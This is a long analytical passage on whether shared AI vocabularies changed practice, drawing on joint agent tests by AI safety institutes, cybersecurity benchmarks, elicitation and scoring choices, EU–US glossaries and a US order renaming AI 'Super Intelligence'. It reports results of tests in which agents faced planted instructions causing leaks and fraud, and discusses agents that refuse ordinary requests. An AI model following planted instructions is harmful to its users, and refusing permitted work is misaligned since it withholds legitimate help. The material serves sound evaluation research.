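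| The user makes an ordinary request that is vague or could go wrong | The agent completes it safely or asks for clarification | It refuses, can't do it or risks causing harm |

An agent that refused everything would pass the first kind of task and fail the third. An incompetent agent would also fail the third, even if it did nothing unsafe. The French team found a single overall pass rate extremely hard to interpret, and the Korean team recommended reporting refusals separately.

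Testers also disagreed about how to classify some tasks, such as a request for an agent to send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. An agent that sends the data passes if the request is considered benign and fails if it isn't. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for partial compliance, but some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task. The first version of the judges' instructions listed only ways to fail, and judges using it sometimes flagged successful outcomes as failures, so the testers rewrote it to define both success and failure.

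Model A passed about 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B about 14–35%. The better AI judge disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The gaps were larger for some types of task. In the Japanese team's analysis of 25 English tasks about leaks through planted instructions, humans passed Model A on 84% and an AI judge passed it on only 28%. For vague requests, the same judge passed Model B on 72% of tasks, while humans passed it on 28%.

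The widest gap between languages was on 13 fraud tasks with planted instructions. Kenyan annotators passed Model A on all 13 in Kiswahili. The Japanese team reported four passes in English and three in Japanese, apparently for the same model. The agent may have behaved differently in Kiswahili, or the annotators may have interpreted "pass" differently. It would have helped to distinguish these explanations if both teams had labeled the same translated transcripts.

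Annotators also differed in how they used the "NA" label, which was meant for cases such as technical failures. Some used it freely, while others forced every response into pass or fail. This affected the results because Seah and colleagues defined the pass rate as passes divided by all tasks, including those marked NA. If an annotator marks 70 of 156 tasks as passes, 66 as failures and 20 as NA, the pass rate is 45%. A colleague who splits those 20 tasks evenly between pass and fail would report 51% for the same agent.

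### One report, two meanings of "hallucination"

The UK led the other strand of the July exercise, on cybersecurity. Three institutes ran two open models, Model E and Model F, on two benchmarks: 40 professional-level hacking challenges from Cybench and 79 tasks from Intercode. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Either result could be reported as "cyber capability", and the choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting the testers changed.

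Both strands also measured hallucination. In the fraud and leakage strand, human annotators looked for invented content, such as tools that didn't exist, and found that at least 89% of outputs were free of it. In the cybersecurity strand, Seah and colleagues counted "factually incorrect, misleading, or unjustified information" and found it in about 66% of Model E's runs and 76% of Model F's. The models and tasks differed, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap. But "unjustified" information is a much broader category than invented content, and includes a hacker's wrong guess about where a password might be. Nearly half of the successful runs contained a hallucination in this broader sense. Someone who read only the headline figures might think that one pair of models was very unreliable and the other almost perfect.

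### Model or system?

The Network's glossary defines an evaluation as tasks for a "model", but the people who rely on the results usually use a system. A bank's chatbot, for example, consists of a model, instructions from the bank, access to accounts and perhaps a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The February 2026 text records agreement that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but it records no agreement on how to do so.

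The July exercise was somewhere in between. Its title question was how safe "models" are as agents, but each model ran inside a simple program with simulated tools and few safeguards. The Canadian team then added a small filter, which detected 100% of the Farsi fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about sensitive information as harmful. The second figure matches 28 of the 29 openly malicious prompts in that category, so the team probably tested only the openly malicious prompts. If so, the filter would have stopped 92 of the 93 malicious tasks in the set. If blocking a task counts as refusing it, a system with the filter would pass at least 59% of all 156 tasks even if it failed every ordinary request, compared with 47% for Model A without the filter.

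Both figures are valid. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model's weights publicly should look at the result for the model alone, because users can leave out the filter. A hospital choosing a product needs the result for the whole system. Testing components separately and adding up the results doesn't work, because components behave differently in different combinations. NIST similarly noted in its 2025 outline for a testing standard that AI components are often hard to break down into units that are easy to evaluate. Singapore's institute took up the question in 2026 and, according to AISI, recommended realistic test environments and metrics that cover both the outcome and how a system reaches it.

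### Best performance or expected use?

Evaluators also have to decide how hard to try to get good results from a model. An institute worried about cyberattacks wants to know what a determined attacker could achieve, so it may improve the prompts, allow more computing power and switch off safeguards. A company buying an assistant wants to know what results its staff will get in ordinary use.

A refusal is a result in a test of safeguards, but it obscures the result in a test of maximum capability, where the Network's guidance allows evaluators to adjust prompts to reduce refusals. One institute could therefore correctly report that a model usually refuses a set of dangerous questions, while another correctly reports that the same model can usually answer them.

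In February 2026, the members used "elicitation" for testing best-case performance. By July, the glossary specified that elicitation can aim for whatever level of performance suits the objective, which is not always the upper limit. This definition is more flexible, but a report that mentions "capability elicitation" now has to explain which level the testers were aiming for.

The scoring rule applied after the test can make the same difference. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others. Those 45 tasks count as solved if one success is enough, but not if every attempt must succeed, so the two scores differ by 57 percentage points. For Model E, with 39 such tasks, the difference is 49 points. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, whereas a company automating its payroll needs every attempt to work.

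Using the same settings for every model can still favour one of them. Model E, for example, did best at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of about 0.85 to 1.0, while Model F did best at 0.55. The guidance therefore treats comparable scoring separately from comparable test conditions. Under it, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but how far they standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

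It is more definite about tuning, advising evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of items and report results on another, since a prompt can happen to suit particular questions. With 200 items, they might explore with four, tune with 150 and keep 46 for the final result. This prevents an inflated score, but a score of 50% on 46 items has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Can a procedure replace a definition?

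The institutes' experience suggests that shared procedures can help evaluators in ways that glossaries can't. The institutes ran three joint tests without agreeing on a definition of "evaluation", and they didn't need one to run the same 40 hacking tasks. Shared software and prompts removed differences that a list of terms would not have revealed. The pass-and-fail table from July 2025 is also far more useful to an annotator than a glossary entry for "safe" would be.

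A strong objection is that the table works only if annotators agree on "harmful", "partial" and "ordinary request", and they often didn't. That doesn't mean a glossary should have come first, because no general definition of "harmful" would have settled the case of the doctor. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on what counts as a pass for each ambiguous task, which amounts to writing many small definitions. Their narrowness makes these definitions precise, but also of little help with the next set of tasks. General terms such as "hallucination", however, recur in every test, and a glossary entry could at least have shown the two strands that they were measuring different things.

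A shared procedure can also spread a mistake. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every institute that ran the task would have given its agents the same wrong name, so their results could have matched closely without measuring the agents' ability properly. The testers found the error by reading transcripts.

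Transcripts can also help governments avoid some disagreements over terms. Under the guidance, evaluators should keep full records of a model's inputs and outputs. If one institute shares its records, another can relabel the responses under its own definitions without repeating the test. But *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), the Canadian institute's follow-up to the open questions, recommends withholding sensitive details such as datasets on chemical and biological weapons. Other governments may have to rely on the original labels for those tests.

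## Judging whether shared terms changed practice

Governments have written, compared or adopted half a dozen AI vocabularies since 2019, and each took months or years of officials' time. Four tests help to judge whether a vocabulary changed anything:

- Uptake: later laws, guidance or test protocols cite it or copy from it.
- Use: people who test AI systems work with it.
- Survival: it outlasts a change of government.
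- Effect: results are easier to compare, or decisions closer, than they would have been without it.

Uptake is the easiest to check, but effect matters most. A vocabulary can spread widely and last for years without altering a single decision.

### What counts as evidence

A citation is the best evidence of uptake. Matching text is weaker evidence, because two documents may share a source. The second edition of the EU–US list and the AI Act define an AI system in nearly the same words because both took them from the OECD. A law passed in 2026 with that wording could have taken it from any of the three. *Lineage Entries*, from the Aspen Institute's technology programme Aspen Digital, labels the definition in the OECD's 2019 Recommendation a "lineage definition", presumably because later definitions derive from it.

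Shared mistakes can reveal copying between glossaries, as they do between medieval manuscripts, because two writers are unlikely to make the same odd slip independently. The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's list of terms has a stray full stop in the middle of its definition of data augmentation. If a ministry's glossary had the same full stop, the ministry almost certainly copied the list, even without a citation.

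The use of shared terms is harder to see from outside. Testers may cite a glossary in the introduction to a report while the annotators work from a separate guide. They may also follow a definition without citing it, because it matches what they would have done anyway. Evidence of use would be in working documents, such as the annotators' instructions and the prompts for AI judges.

Published results can sometimes show that a shared definition was not used. The second edition of the EU–US list defines "confabulation" and gives "hallucination" as another name for it. Fifteen months after that edition appeared, the two strands of the Network's July 2025 exercise counted hallucinations under different definitions, so at most one strand can have used the list's definition.

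The fact that a text is still available doesn't show that its terms have survived. NIST's website has both editions of the EU–US list, but an old PDF stays online unless someone removes it. A name can also stay while its meaning changes, or disappear while its definition remains in force. Some definitions last longer than the document they came from. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, but NIST's security glossary still has the order's definition of red-teaming, and California's law on frontier models has the order's compute threshold.

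Measuring the effect of a shared term requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. The two institutes in the opening example agreed about 80 of model A's 100 answers and disagreed about the 20 partial ones. Suppose they adopt a shared definition of refusal, then test model B, which gives no partial answers, and agree about all 100 answers. Agreement has risen from 80% to 100% because the models differ, not because of the definition. To measure the definition's effect, the institutes would have to label the same answers under their own definitions and again under the shared one.

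High agreement can also arise largely by chance. If two annotators each picked five of 100 answers at random and labelled the other 95 as refusals, they would still agree on about 90 answers.

When governments' decisions become more similar, it is even harder to attribute the change to shared terms, since governments can converge for unrelated reasons. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that Brussels and Washington are gradually moving closer on AI governance even as their relations worsen. If that's right, an EU regulator and a US regulator may reach the same decision in 2026 without being influenced by a shared list of terms from 2024.

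The EU–US list allows a rough comparison between the terms that the experts defined and those they left pending. If the list had an effect, later EU and US documents should have converged more on the defined terms than on the pending ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the pending terms included those that legislators were fighting over, which would have been harder to align anyway. A better control group would be technical terms that the experts neither defined nor listed as pending, such as interpretability.

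### The EU–US list after the last council meeting

The EU and the US released the second edition at the council's sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. The council was supposed to meet twice a year, but it did not meet again in the following eleven months. In March 2025, the Polish Institute of International Affairs judged in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* that the council would most likely lapse. The institute expected the Trump administration to ignore the council without formally abolishing it, since few people had heard of it and abolishing it would take some effort.

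Doubts about the council began earlier. The ministers at Leuven had themselves encouraged both sides to reflect on the future of their cooperation, and the European Commission ordered a survey of opinion, reported in the *EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (TTC) Stakeholder Consultation Summary Report*. *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, valued the regular contact between officials but found that the council had mostly failed to produce groundbreaking results. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) noted that Congress had no formal role in approving what the council agreed, so legislators might ask how long its results would last unless they were enacted in US law.

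The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the big EU–US trade text of the following year, mentions neither the council nor the list. It has 19 points, and AI comes up only in a plan for the EU to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The statement deals with matters such as tariffs, gas and lobsters, where a glossary would be unlikely to appear, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody was using the list. But the statement does cover standards. The two sides intend to recognise each other's car standards, promise to negotiate mutual recognition on cybersecurity, and want their standards bodies to work together. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had hoped the AI roadmap would lead to mutual recognition, which the two sides were still willing to pursue in 2025, but not for AI.

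Relations then got worse in a way that no glossary could have prevented. Scott describes the US attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point for European officials, and calls even promising areas of digital cooperation "non-starters".

At least two analyses from after April 2024 mention the list as something the council had produced, but neither borrows a definition from it. The Congressional Research Service noted that the two sides had published an update. PISM credited the council with having "unified" approaches to AI terminology, which overstates the result, since the experts had left 37 terms undefined and disclaimed full harmonisation. The clearest known borrowing is still the entry for "accountability" in NTIA's glossary. There may well be others, because a company or ministry could use the list in an internal guide without outsiders noticing, so the known record supports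 only the conclusion that there has been little visible uptake.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary has done much better. European rules obliged national standards bodies to implement it, so its adoption across Europe doesn't show that they agreed with the definitions. Voluntary borrowing is better evidence. *AI Technology Concepts*, a specification hosted by W3C, the web's main standards body, models its concepts on ISO/IEC 22989 and the AI Act, among other sources. Anyone who builds on that specification is partly using ISO/IEC's vocabulary, perhaps without knowing it.

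### From "safety" to "security", and from AI to SI

Between February 2025 and September 2026, governments replaced several of the names they had been cooperating under. Some of these changes came with new work, while others mostly meant updating websites.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after a change of government. Ministers said its work wouldn't change, although they also announced a new team on criminal misuse. The cybersecurity tests that Britain led for the Network in July 2025 could count as either safety or security work. The initials stayed the same, so "AISI" in a report could refer to either name.

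The American institute changed more. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Glossary of AI Governance Terms*. The Commerce Department gave it additional tasks, including assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that the department considered burdensome for American companies. The centre continued testing, and NIST published its draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. The new name dropped "safety", but the centre kept working on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which many people would call safety risks.

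The Network dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. In its announcement, the UK government used the word only in the Network's old name and described the Network as having existed since November 2024 to build shared approaches to measuring what advanced AI can do. But the founding mission statement was about understanding and reducing safety risks. If anything was lost, it was the aim of reducing risks, which the announcement leaves out. The members' projects hardly changed, since they ran joint tests under the old name and wrote guidance on testing under the new one.

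President Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls this "ushering in Super Intelligence". The law firm Wiley's client alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order also keeps the legal definition from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which matches the OECD's 2019 wording.

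A spam filter meets the legal definition because it makes predictions for an objective that people have set, so a federal agency that mentions one in a new report should call it Super Intelligence. This is odd because no spam filter comes close to what the industry means by the word. "Superintelligence" there typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

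So far the order has changed little besides wording. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey calls the immediate change linguistic and says the practical difficulty is managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems. Agencies are already mixing them. Giella found a State Department page that describes a project as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement have "AI" in their names. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order gives agencies no deadline, so a page that still uses "AI" isn't necessarily a violation.

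Other American officials refused to follow. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from the same state, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near superintelligence.

The two vocabularies could still complicate international work. Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and state laws, and NIST has begun to update its communications. An official in Brussels who searches new American documents for "artificial intelligence" will miss any that say only "SI". Anyone who measures uptake by counting a phrase might mistake the change of wording in October 2026 for a drop in the US government's interest in AI.

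The order also illustrates the Congressional Research Service's point about durability. The President could change the name by signing an order, but only Congress can change the definition, because it is in a statute. The President's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. If Congress adopts a narrower or broader definition, the change could affect which systems federal laws cover, not only what they are called.

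### The argument from cost

People who want common terms usually argue that shared language reduces the work of cooperating. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's first edition calls "converging, interoperable approaches" to defining AI risks essential. For example, if each of the Network's ten members published six test reports a year, and each of the other nine spent one working day finding out what the terms in each report meant, that would take 540 working days a year. A glossary that took ten people 30 days each to write would require 300 days of work. If it removed the problem completely, it would save that much time in about seven months.

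If it removed only a tenth of the problem, it would take five and a half years, and by then half of the terms might be out of date. The dispute is therefore about how much of the work of reading a foreign report comes from its vocabulary. Most of that work may come from missing settings, unfamiliar software or a dataset that the other institute can't share.

The view that shared terms make cooperation easier would be weakened if institutes with a common glossary took as long to interpret each other's reports as institutes without one. The only evidence so far is indirect. Shared prompts and software saved time in the Network's second joint exercise, but those are procedures, not terms, and the testers managed without an agreed definition of "evaluation". The breakdown in EU–US relations isn't evidence against the view, because shared terms don't help when one side doesn't want to cooperate.

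### The argument from values and power

Critics reply that choosing a definition means choosing who gets to decide. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people who write or interpret AI laws, assumes that no single definition of AI is correct and treats each one as a choice that can affect a law's scope, its enforcement and which institution has authority. On this view, governments that announce a shared term may have postponed the argument over those choices, or settled it in favour of whoever wrote the first draft.

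The entry for "human values for AI" in the second edition of the EU–US list is a good example. It says that designing values into AI "implies negotiation of different values" and requires awareness of the economic interests involved. Its stated basis is "EU and U.S. values" and an academic source. The two sides thus agreed that values have to be negotiated, but the entry doesn't name any values or explain what to do when two of them conflict. A European and an American official could both endorse it and still disagree about whether a chatbot should repeat a legal but hateful opinion when a user asks for it.

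This view would be hard to defend if governments that shared a definition also agreed on hard cases like that one. It also holds only if someone was misled. The EU and the US never concealed that they disagreed about regulation, and the experts published a list of the terms they had left out, so it is hard to argue that they misled anyone. The criticism fits better where readers rely on a word for reassurance, as in the charge that red-teaming is "security theater".

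"Super Intelligence" is the reverse case. The federal government and California now use different names for much the same technology. This makes their political disagreement obvious, but it also makes it harder to see how much their definitions still have in common.

### The argument for loose terms

Diplomats sometimes choose vague wording on purpose, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained there was one China, but didn't say whether it agreed. The two governments could then deal with each other for decades without resolving the status of Taiwan.

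The technique has drawbacks, and the best-known example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, from 1967. Its English text called on Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict", with no "the" or "all" before "territories". The French text can be read as "from the territories". The wording helped the resolution pass, but governments have argued ever since about how much land it covers.

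Sociologists have a related idea that doesn't depend on anyone being deliberately vague. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Its director wanted data for theories about evolution and the environment, its patron wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing wildlife, and many trappers wanted money. They all worked with the same specimens, labels and maps. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects because they are loosely defined in common use, but each group can define them more tightly for its own work. For example, the museum's standard forms told collectors what to record about each animal, and collectors could fill them in without caring about evolution.

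The Network's umbrella phrase "advanced AI systems" works in much the same way, because each member can apply its own precise definition at home. Shared transcripts are an even better example, because each institute can label them by its own rules. Blockmans (2026) similarly argues in *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda* that the EU and the US can work together on AI safety and cybersecurity without making their regulations uniform.

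A vague term becomes a boundary object only if the groups that share it also use it to get joint work done. It would count against the case for loose terms if the groups never did such work, or if they did it and then found that they had measured different things. The Network's record is mixed. Loose wording let ten governments agree on how to assess risk without first defining "risk", which might have taken years. But when annotators had to decide whether a particular answer was a pass, the ambiguity carried over into the results. Ambiguity seems to help governments start a joint project, but it causes problems once someone has to assign a score.

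### Scores for six vocabularies

In the table below, "no evidence" means that the known documents don't answer the question. It doesn't mean that the vocabulary failed.

| Vocabulary | Uptake | Use by testers | Survival | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US list | Weak: one clear borrowing | No evidence | Weak: the text is online, but the council stopped meeting | No evidence |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Strong: a European standard, and a source for W3C | No evidence | Strong: in force since 2022 | No evidence |
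| OECD definition of an AI system | Strong: copied into several laws | Not a testing term | Strong: the 2019 wording outlasted "AI" in new federal documents | Some: laws cover similar systems but impose different duties |
| NIST's crosswalks | Some: a basis for two Japanese guides | No evidence | Some: NIST still lists them | No evidence |
| US–China glossaries | No evidence | No evidence | Some: both sides added terms after the US government changed | No evidence |
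| The Network's 2026 guidance | Too early to tell | Some: members ran joint tests while writing it | Too early to tell | Some for shared prompts and software, no evidence for the glossary |

A few of these scores are debatable. The US–China glossaries may look stronger on survival than they are, because the people who wrote them don't work for either government and so didn't lose their jobs when the government changed in one of the countries. Survival is also an easier test for ISO/IEC 22989 than for the EU–US list, because no single government can end the standard.

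Nearly all of the gaps are in the columns for use and effect. The Network could fill some of the gaps on effect with little extra work because its members already keep transcripts. Five institutes could label the same 200 responses, with half of each institute's annotators using its own definition of "refusal" and the other half using a shared one. With 200 responses, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of five to six percentage points. A rise to 95% would be good evidence that the shared definition had helped, but a rise to 83% could easily be due to chance.
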